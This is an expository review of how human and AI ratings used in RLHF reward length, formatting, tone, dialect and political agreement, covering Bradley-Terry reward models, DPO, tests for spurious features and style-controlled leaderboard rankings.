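# Style, dialect and ideology in human and AI judgments of text quality

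## How ratings of text become training signals

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. To make the model useful, developers collect ratings of its answers from people or other AI systems, then train it to write answers that would earn good ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use ratings as what Lambert calls a proxy. But raters respond to how an answer is written as well as to what it says. They often give higher marks to text that is longer, better formatted, more confident, closer to a standard dialect or politically agreeable, and a model trained on their ratings can learn the same preferences.

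*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" as an illustration. One answer is a single ten-word sentence, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." A 41-word version adds jogging, cycling and cortisol but hardly changes the advice. The paper also turns a similar sentence into a numbered list. Another answer could combine the two changes, with a heading and a numbered list that gives each of the same three benefits its own padded sentence. If a rater prefers this list to the ten-word answer, the comparison enters the dataset as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label for the one the rater chose.

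The label does not show why the rater chose the list. Perhaps it was easier to scan, or its length suggested care, or the rater had no preference but had to choose. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some choices express stable preferences, while others are formed on the spot from whatever stands out or come from people with no opinion. Still others, they argue, depend on how raters interpret the question, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgments about values, where opinions are least settled, and they accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably do rest on stable preferences. The exercise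 pair offers a concrete comparison, but the two answers do not differ in substance, so the rater has little except style to go on.

### Who rates, and on what instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guesses could be wrong. A customer who wants a quick reminder about exercise may not share the taste of a contractor who is paid to read carefully. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*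 (2026) notes more generally that one user may welcome detail that another finds verbose.

Later projects recruited specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped any comparison where those three differed by more than two points. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering. The filtering presumably removed some real differences of taste along with careless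 votes.

Their instructions told raters to generally favour answers that paragraphs, lists or tables made more readable. Raters were also told to ignore length in most cases, to mark down irrelevant detail as a fault of clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer in a tie. Under these rules, raters would credit the exercise list for its layout but mark it down for its padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who recruited raters in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, asked them to pay close attention to both content and formatting, and allowed them to declare a tie. Raters who prefer lists may therefore be partly following instructions, which is one reason why a link between style and ratings is not automatically a bias.

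Users also act as raters. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put their own question to two models and vote for one of the answers. Increasingly, the rater is an AI judge, a language model prompted to score answers or pick the better of two. Two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, take their labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than from people. Wang and colleagues object that such labels can be no more accurate than GPT-4 itself, which scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a test with known right choices. They add that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

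Developers seldom say explicitly what a rater's opinion is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may stand in for the designers and try to judge as the designers would. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public whose verdict settles the matter. The wording of the task pushes raters towards one role or another. Raters asked which response best fits company policy are standing in for the designers, while raters asked what most people would find offensive are supplying evidence. The role also affects how votes should be combined. If six raters in ten prefer the exercise list and all ten are standing in for the designers, the four dissenting votes are noise and the list wins. If the raters are evidence of what the public likes,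 the finding is the 60% figure, which is lost when the label records only the majority's choice.

### From choices to scores

Training requires a number for each answer, and raters mostly supply choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer to a prompt has a score r, and that the probability of a rater choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

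P(answer 1 chosen) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give answer 1 a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that answer 1 wins.

Suppose the terse answer about exercise scores 1 and the list scores 2. Raters should then choose the list 73% of the time. Scores of 101 and 102 give the same prediction, because adding 100 to both scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, in general, two sets of scores predict identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Since that amount can be different for every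 prompt, a score of 2 for an answer about exercise is hard to compare with a score of 5 for an answer about tax law. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that a single score is not a probability that the answer is right. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would put the scores on a common scale, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory permits them, but raters usually compare answers to the same prompt.

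The score is whatever number best reproduces the raters' choices, and the formula has no term for quality. If raters lean towards lists, lists raise the score. The formula also puts all raters on one scale. A lead of 0.41 points corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, whether 60% of raters always choose the list or every rater chooses it 60% of the time.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a language model whose final layer gives a single number, the score, instead of a prediction of the next word. Developers feed it the preference pairs and adjust its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

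loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the two are level, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores two points below. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Any property of the text that helps to distinguish chosen from rejected answers can affect the score, because the loss has no terms for accuracy, clarity or length.

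Reward models often fail to predict human choices. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the ratings of four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose ratings they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, so the models probably could not have done much better. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model whose training data included 160,800 pairs released by the AI company Anthropic. In 26% of those pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the human rater had rejected. Errors in the human labels may explain some of these mismatches, since a separate AI rater also tended to disagree with the human on those pairs.

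Reward models and AI judges both evaluate answers. A reward model scores one answer at a time, which makes it convenient for training. An AI judge typically reads two answers along with written instructions and picks the better one. Developers use its verdicts to compare finished models and to label new preference pairs.

### Training a policy against the scores

The language model under training is called the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without a brake, the policy could soon drift into kinds of text that no rater ever judged, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the standard version, the policy is trained to maximise the average of

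r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

where p is the probability that the policy writes the answer and p₀ is the probability that the starting model would have done so. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The weight β sets the price of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

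p(answer) is proportional to p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the terse answer and the list, and the list scores one point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the list 2.7 times as often as the terse answer. With β at 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with β at 0.1 it is about 22,000. Training can amplify a modest preference among raters in this way, though actual training runs stop well short of the ideal policy.

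The constant for each prompt cancels here too, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor. The spread of the scores, however, affects the policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

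Some developers skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the score in terms of the policy's probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. When they put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, the constant dropped out, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). If raters preferred lists, the policy can learn that preference from their labels, but there is no separate reward model to inspect for it.

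Lambert describes preference training as one of three stages that follow a modern model's initial training on large amounts of text. Another stage trains the model to follow instructions, and the newest rewards answers that can be checked, for instance in mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, so it is the natural place to look for the effects of raters' tastes.

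### Measures of size

Studies of these tastes report their results in several units.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of comparisons won by the answer that has the feature | Lists win 655 of 1,000 comparisons with plain prose, a win rate of 65.5% |
| Correlation | How closely a feature and the ratings move together, from −1 to 1 | Bharadwaj and colleagues found an average of +0.36 between five features of answers and reward-model choices |
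| Logistic coefficient | Change in the log odds of winning for one more unit of the feature, other measured features being equal | A coefficient of 0.64 for having a list multiplies the odds of winning by 1.9 |
| Cohen's d | Difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation | Average ratings of 4.6 and 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8 give d = 0.5 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models and looked at those where only one answer was structured, for example as a list. The structured answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but according to Wang and colleagues, the collection mixes datasets labelled by people with datasets labelled by language models. The logistic coefficient for this win rate is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64. If the order of the two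 answers is random, the same win rate corresponds to a correlation of 2 × 0.655 − 1 = 0.31.

A logistic coefficient has the same unit as a Bradley-Terry score, so a reward model that reproduced these choices exactly, using only the presence of a list, would score an answer with a list 0.64 points higher than one without. In real data, the answers always differ in other ways too. Those with lists may also be longer or more complete, and a regression that includes length can give the list a quite different coefficient from the one implied by the raw win rate.

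Researchers can also analyze the scores directly. Revel and colleagues regressed reward scores on 19 features of the text, with a separate constant for each prompt to account for the arbitrary shift in the scores. With other features equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that was not eloquent. The reward model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. A gap of 0.81 points would be relatively larger in a model whose scores were closer together, so dividing by the standard deviation, as Cohen's d does, makes gaps easier to compare across models.

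## When a link between style and judged quality is a bias

A logistic coefficient or a Cohen's d measures how strongly a style feature goes with high ratings, but the number alone does not show that anything is wrong with the ratings. If longer answers tend to win, four explanations are possible, and several can hold at once:

- The style makes the answer better. A longer answer has room for a step or an exception that the reader needs.
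- A third factor causes both. Someone who knows the subject well tends to write more and to get more right, and raters reward the correctness.
- The rater uses the style as a shortcut. Checking an answer takes effort, so the rater takes length as a sign of care.
- The rater simply likes the style, and would choose the longer answer even after learning that the extra words add nothing.

Researchers who study school essays have the same dispute about length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between a written response's length and its score. Some researchers think a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, so length is part of what the test should measure. Others think length is partly or wholly irrelevant and misleads raters. The answer may depend on the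 criterion. In one study of primary schools that the paper cites, length correlated at 0.62 with overall quality but only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The most informative experiment changes only the style of a text and records both the ratings and a separate measure of quality, such as a fact-check or the reader's success at a task.

| Explanation | Do ratings change? | Does measured quality change? | Further evidence |
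|---|---|---|---|
| Style improves the answer | Yes | Yes | Readers do better with the restyled answer |
| Third factor | No | No | The link disappears among answers that are level on that factor |
| Shortcut | Yes | No | The effect shrinks when raters have the time and knowledge to check the substance |
| Taste | Yes | No | Raters keep their choice after learning that the substance is the same |

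*Judging the Judges* (2026) applies part of this scheme to AI judges. In 50 "expansion" pairs, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. In "truncation" pairs, the shorter answer has lost content. A judge that responds only to length should prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds only to quality should prefer it only in the truncation pairs. Three of the judges fell between these patterns. They picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of truncation pairs, but they also leaned towards the longer answer in expansion pairs, giving it credit that its content did not justify.

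A separate measure of quality can also help when nobody has edited the text. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between answers to clinical cases with the answers' scores on a safety rubric. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of the rubric. This makes it hard to argue that longer answers were preferred because they were safer, though the extra length could have improved something the rubric did not cover.

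A preference for longer answers is sometimes a preference for more information. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Hu and colleagues split the win rates that AI judges award into two parts, one for desirability regardless of length and one for the amount of information. They argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. This supports the explanation that length improves the answer, if the reader can use the information.

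Shortcuts and tastes are the hardest to separate because they lead to the same choices. Whether a taste is a bias also depends on the raters' role. A liking for lists should count in the ratings if the raters are there to express their own preferences, but it is an error if they are judging on behalf of a company that wants plain prose.

### Spurious features

Lamparth and colleagues define exactly what it means for a feature to have no bearing on quality. Take a set of answers and a list of features measured on each of them. A feature is spurious if the expected true quality, given the prompt and the other features, does not depend on it:

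E[Q | prompt, other features, this feature] = E[Q | prompt, other features]

Q is true quality, and E[Q | …] is the average of Q over the answers that fit the description after the bar. For example, several answers to the question about exercise might give the same three benefits, equally accurately and clearly. If the 60-word answers among them are on average no better than the 30-word ones, length is spurious. Length may still predict quality across all answers to the question, since longer answers probably mention more benefits.

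Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features are on the list. If the list omits the number of benefits, length carries information about quality and is no longer spurious. If the list includes both the number of words and the number of spaces, the formula classifies both as spurious, even if length matters a great deal. This is because an English text has roughly one fewer space than it has words, so neither number adds anything once the other is known. Lamparth and colleagues therefore require that almost every answer have another possible answer that differs only in the feature being tested. They admit that this condition is fragile for features that count items in a text, since a very short answer, for instance, has little room for exclamation marks.

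By this definition, a rater or reward model is biased if a spurious feature changes its verdict while the prompt and the other features stay the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a similar standard to test reward models on school mathematics. Each question comes with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. Under the paper's standard, length should make no difference when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never leads a model to prefer a wrong answer. A model can meet this standard even if its scores are related to length in other cases.

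Other researchers use "spurious" differently. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two meanings. In the first, every simple correlation between a single feature of a text and its label is spurious, on the view that language is too complex for one feature to determine the label. In the second, which comes from research on causation, a correlation is spurious if it lacks a direct causal explanation. Lamparth and colleagues' usage is close to the second. They regard the causal meaning as the basic idea, and their formula as the part of it that can be observed in data.

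### A link without a bias

Suppose that raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs the longer answer is the more accurate one, and in 40 the shorter one is. The raters care only about accuracy, and they pick the more accurate answer 80% of the time. The longer answer then wins

60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 48 + 8 = 56 times.

In a dataset of these choices, the longer answer wins 56% of the time, a logistic coefficient of ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24, even though nobody cares about length. Better raters would strengthen this link. If they picked the more accurate answer 90% of the time, the longer one would win 58% of the time. A growing link between length and ratings can therefore mean that the raters are improving.

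The longer answer wins 80% of the pairs in which it is more accurate and 20% of the pairs in which it is not. These percentages are equally far above and below 50%, so a regression that includes accuracy gives length a coefficient of zero. Raters who ignored accuracy and chose the longer answer 56% of the time would produce the same overall percentage, but the longer answer would win 56% of the pairs in both groups, and the coefficient for length would stay at 0.24.

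This check requires knowing which answer in each pair is more accurate, and small errors in those judgments distort the result substantially. Suppose a fact-checker labels the pairs and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The longer answer wins 44 of the 58 pairs labeled "longer is more accurate" and 12 of the other 42. The regression coefficient for length is now about 0.11, nearly half of the original 0.24, entirely because of the fact-checker's mistakes.

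### Why preference data cannot settle the question

A preference dataset records raters' choices, not the true quality of the answers. Suppose longer answers really are better by half a point, and raters perceive quality correctly. Now suppose instead that length makes no difference to quality, but raters add half a point for it. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices in both cases for every possible pair. More data would estimate the half point more precisely without showing whether it comes from the answers or the raters. Lamparth and colleagues make the more general point that many reward functions fit the same preferences, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one, however large the sample.

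Answering even the narrower question of what causes raters' choices requires assumptions that ordinary data collection tends to violate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe two that matter here. The first is that nothing unobserved influences both the texts raters see and the choices they make. They give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. A model trained on the pooled votes could predict that people in general like jargon.

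The second assumption is that the data contain every combination of features. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and concise are rare, and there is little evidence about whether raters want completeness or elaboration. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how such gaps affect accuracy, using answers from UltraFeedback that have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They created artificial preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then trained reward models on sets with different correlations between the two scores. On new pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% for a model trained on uncorrelated scores to 57.8% for one trained at a correlation of 0.9. On pairs like those in training, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would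 have missed most of the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem could realistically occur in practice.

### Regression on natural pairs

One way to measure a style effect is to take pairs of answers as they occur and use regression to adjust for their other differences. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang do this with votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Their Bradley-Terry model has a coefficient for each language model's strength and others for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so answers of 500 and 520 words differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33.

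The method works on real questions and needs no new text. But the strength coefficient describes a model's average performance, so it cannot adjust for a particular answer that is both longer and better than the model's usual answers. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational for this kind of reason. They give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

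A regression can also adjust for too much. If length improves answers only by making them more complete, a regression that includes completeness will estimate the effect of length as zero. That estimate is correct for two equally complete answers, but a developer who relied on it to cut every answer by half would lose content.

### Counterfactual pairs

The alternative is to make pairs that differ in one feature and see which one raters prefer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *JudgmentBench*, with practising lawyers as raters. They prompted a language model to write legal work products at three levels of quality, from "intermediate" to "excellent". The better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a regression on those choices could not have separated quality from length. The team therefore reversed the length gap by rewriting the weaker output to be longer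 than the excellent one by about the same amount. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version aimed at 1,300.

Twelve lawyers judged 300 such pairs. Their preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues interpret the change with a simple model, in which quality adds the same amount Q both times while length adds L before the reversal and subtracts L after it:

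before = 50% + Q + L and after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for L from 5.7 to 20.5 points. Yang and colleagues also caution that L is not a pure measure of bias, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis. In the original comparisons, slower judgments favoured the higher-quality output, which was nearly always the longer one, more often than quick judgments did (70.8% against 64.9%). If the lawyers had used length only as a shortcut when in a hurry, the quick judgments would probably have favoured the longer output more often. The lawyers who took more time may have been finding real merit in it.

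An experiment of this type depends on an accurate measure of quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues gave 84 trainee teachers essays chosen so that length was unrelated to professional raters' scores, reasoning that any effect of length would then indicate a bias. The trainees tended to give length less weight than the professionals had. They may have undervalued it, as Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude. But if the professionals had overrated long essays, a long essay would be worse than a short one with the same score, and trainees who marked it down would be right.

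### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually need thousands of counterfactual pairs, so they have a language model rewrite the answers. The trouble is that a language model asked to change one feature tends to tidy up others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a remedy, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It rewrites each answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out of the comparison. For an answer that has the feature, the estimated effect is

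r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed)

and for an answer without it, the effect is r(feature added) − r(feature added, then removed). Averaging over all answers gives the estimate for the reward model r.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the idea by estimating the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o, asked only to change the opening, started the review with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite restored "It was great", kept the correct spelling, and again scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, zero. As the team added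 more typos, the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero, while estimates from single rewrites and raw averages moved away from it. RATE also often gives quite different results from raw averages on real reward models.

The proof that errors cancel assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Spelling corrections plausibly satisfy the first assumption, but changes in length are less likely to. A second rewrite that shortens the padded exercise answer would probably remove its added details too, so the two rewrites would still differ in content as well as length. The second assumption fails if, for example, polished grammar raises a reward model's score more in a long answer than in a short one.

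Reber and colleagues add that nobody has a ground truth for whether a rewrite is a good counterfactual, so researchers have to read samples and judge for themselves. The rewrite also depends on the wording of the instruction, such as whether it says "more helpful" or "more helpful, with additional relevant information". And RATE measures only how a reward model responds to a feature, not whether that response is a mistake. To address this, Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 RATE pairs for each feature, collected three votes per pair, and used the human preference rate as the baseline for models. This comparison shows where models differ from people, but it can't detect a shortcut that both share.

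### Hard cases

Worked steps in a mathematical solution add length, but they also let the reader check the result, so length is partly informative. Lamparth and colleagues note that their definition will generally class a partly informative feature as relevant. If "shows the necessary steps" is listed as a separate feature, length beyond those steps may turn out to be spurious. The value of extra words also depends on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best degree of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so a single reward or penalty per word would be wrong for at least one of them.

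A hedge such as "this may not apply to you" improves an answer when the claim is uncertain and weakens it when the claim is well established. Suppose it adds one point of quality in half of all cases and subtracts one in the other half. Its average effect is zero, but it is not spurious, because the definition applies to each prompt and each combination of other features separately. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation words. A model should ignore the first kind, but even an ideal model must use the second. Hedges are of the second kind, and raters are biased if they reward or punish them without regard to whether the doubt is justified.

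Suppose a user asks a question in African American English (AAE) and gets the same information in either AAE or Standard American English. If true quality means accuracy and completeness, the reply's dialect is irrelevant, and a rater who marks down the AAE version for its dialect is biased. If quality includes how well the reply suits this user, matching the user's dialect may make the reply better or worse. The definition of bias doesn't determine which standard is right, and whether replies should mirror a user's dialect depends on what users want. But under either standard, it is a bias to give one dialect a fixed bonus regardless of who is asking and what they need.

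Ratings can be linked to political agreement just because raters reward accuracy. If crime fell last year, accurate raters will prefer an answer that says so to one that says crime rose, even if the opposition's supporters dislike hearing it. Their ratings will then line up with the government's message. If the government's supporters prefer the more accurate answer in 60 of 100 such pairs, the raters from the earlier example will side with them 56 times without any political leaning. Forcing the total back to 50 would reward some false answers. A fairer test compares equally true answers that differ only in which party they please, though people who disagree about politics often disagree about the facts as well.

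## Length, formatting and warmth in human and AI preferences

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, and the site ranks language models by those votes, so a model can rise in the ranking by writing in a style that visitors like. Li and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of each model's position came from style.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The regression predicts each vote from the two models' strengths, β, and four differences in style, z:

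P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four differences are in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight of one of them. For length, the proportional difference is

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

where length is a count of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The result always lies between −1 and 1. The ten-word answer about exercise and its 41-word version differ by roughly 31/51, or 0.61. If γ₁ were 0.5, this difference would add 0.30 to the log odds, and the longer answer would win 58% of the votes between two equally strong models. A ranking without style control would credit that advantage to the model that tends to write more. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that relies on an AI judge, also corrects for length, with a different formula.

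Length had the largest effect, and the three formatting features had only secondary effects. When Li and colleagues controlled for all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. The two small models had apparently ranked higher partly because their answers were long and well formatted, although the controls may also have removed some credit that those answers deserved.

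### Warmth and emojis

In 2025, Arena, the organisation that runs the site, added emoji counts and tone to the regression. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones and instructed the model to ignore the user's messages. The tones included "very positive" (enthusiastic and highly encouraging), "neutral" (calm and factual) and "negative" (slightly dismissive or mildly critical).

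Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The first figure is close to the 65.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structured answers over unstructured ones. The second probably reflects helpfulness as well as warmth, since a dismissive answer may also do less of what the user asked. These are raw win rates, not adjusted for which model wrote each answer, so they would overstate the preference for warmth if the better models of the time were also the warmer ones.

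The regression accounts for model strength. When it included tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena also ran a version without the formatting features, in which positive tone still had a strong positive effect. That version may overstate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may also contain more lists and bold text, whose effect would then be counted under tone.

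Visitors preferred very negative answers to negative ones 65% of the time and to neutral ones 54% of the time, so they did not always favor more warmth. Arena suggests that some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for a model that complies. A fixed bonus for cheerfulness would mispredict those votes. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to give plain facts.

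### Length and waiting time on Showdown

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, runs a similar ranking on its own chat application. During a conversation, the application offers the user a comparison between the current model and a hidden opponent. Users can decline before seeing either answer. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The remaining 13% were presumably ties. Without ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

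A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, far more than the padding in the exercise example. If the log odds rose evenly with each token, 100 extra tokens would raise the longer answer's share from 50% to only about 51.5%. Scale AI's regression uses the absolute difference in tokens, whereas Li and colleagues use the proportional difference, so a weight for length means little without its formula. For example, 31 extra words in a very short answer hardly count on the first measure but count a great deal on the second.

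Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 up from ninth to fifth. The o3 API often returned plain text, which Scale AI showed to users unchanged, so the model's low rank was partly due to presentation that another application could have fixed.

Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Both answers appear on the screen as the models write them, so users can see which is slower. Scale AI guesses that people subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. This would be an unusually clear shortcut, since waiting time isn't part of the text. But a model may also be slow because it thinks through the problem before answering, which Scale AI found helped on difficult prompts. When Scale AI controlled only for loading time, the thinking version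 of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh, though some of that drop may have come from penalizing the model for better answers.

### What votes leave open

Nobody assigned length, tone or waiting time at random on either site, so unmeasured differences between the answers may explain part of every effect. Li and colleagues, Arena and Scale AI all acknowledge this, and Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials.

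The figures also may not apply to other users and prompts. Showdown's users have a median age of 31, and 88.6% have a college degree. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Most of the rest are questions, small talk and requests for text. A preference for long answers in casual conversation may not carry over to programmers who want a one-line fix.

Developers make a mistake when they treat a ranking based on win rates as a measure of knowledge or skill, or when they train a model for doctors on the preferences of people making small talk. Win rates can't show that the voters were wrong to like cheerful answers.

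### Preference datasets

The same tastes appear in datasets that developers use for training. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) analysed two of them. HH-RLHF contains answers by language models and people's choices between them, while SHP contains replies that people wrote on Reddit. The team gave GPT-4o 1,000 preferred answers from each dataset and had it describe what set each answer apart from a few others. A smaller model then helped select the 50 descriptions most useful for reconstructing the texts. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10 on each of these features, and a linear model used the ratings to predict people's choices.

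The table gives some of the largest coefficients, which are positive for features that went with winning.

| Feature in HH-RLHF | Coefficient | Feature in SHP | Coefficient |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Educational content | 0.283 | Surprise | 0.217 |
| Clear, distinct sections | 0.206 | Minimal detail and context | −0.172 |
| Detailed explanations and examples | 0.197 | Longer and more detailed | 0.170 |
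| Polite acknowledgment | 0.187 | Playful, whimsical tone | 0.159 |
| Direct, personal address | −0.097 | Definitive negative tone | 0.122 |

Detail has a positive weight in both HH-RLHF and the Reddit dataset, but tone preferences differ. Politeness helped in HH-RLHF, while playfulness and outright negativity both helped on Reddit. "Warmth" is therefore too broad a label for what raters reward, and a reward model trained on one of these datasets would learn tone preferences that fit the other poorly.

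In SHP, "minimal detail" and "longer and more detailed" are near opposites, so the effect of length is split between their coefficients. GPT-4 produced the ratings, and it may have rated good answers as more "educational" simply because they were good. The model with all 50 features predicted only about 68% of choices in either dataset, where guessing would get 50%, so much of what decided the choices was noise or features not on the list.

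### Shortcuts in a benchmark

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on answers with known right choices. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched the benchmark's six subsets for surface patterns that reveal the right choice. A language model proposed patterns as short computer tests, such as "the answer has more than 300 words". The program ran every test on part of the data, kept those that predicted the right choice, and then checked them on held-out data.

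The report gives each pattern an odds ratio, which is the odds that an answer with the pattern carries a given label, divided by the same odds for answers without it. In the Focus subset, which tests whether reward models prefer answers that stay on topic, answers of more than 300 words were more often the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.39. Of these long answers, 82% were rejected, which implies that about 42% of the shorter ones were. Having more than three bullet points was almost as strongly associated with rejection (6.11), and the phrase "In summary," somewhat less so (4.94).

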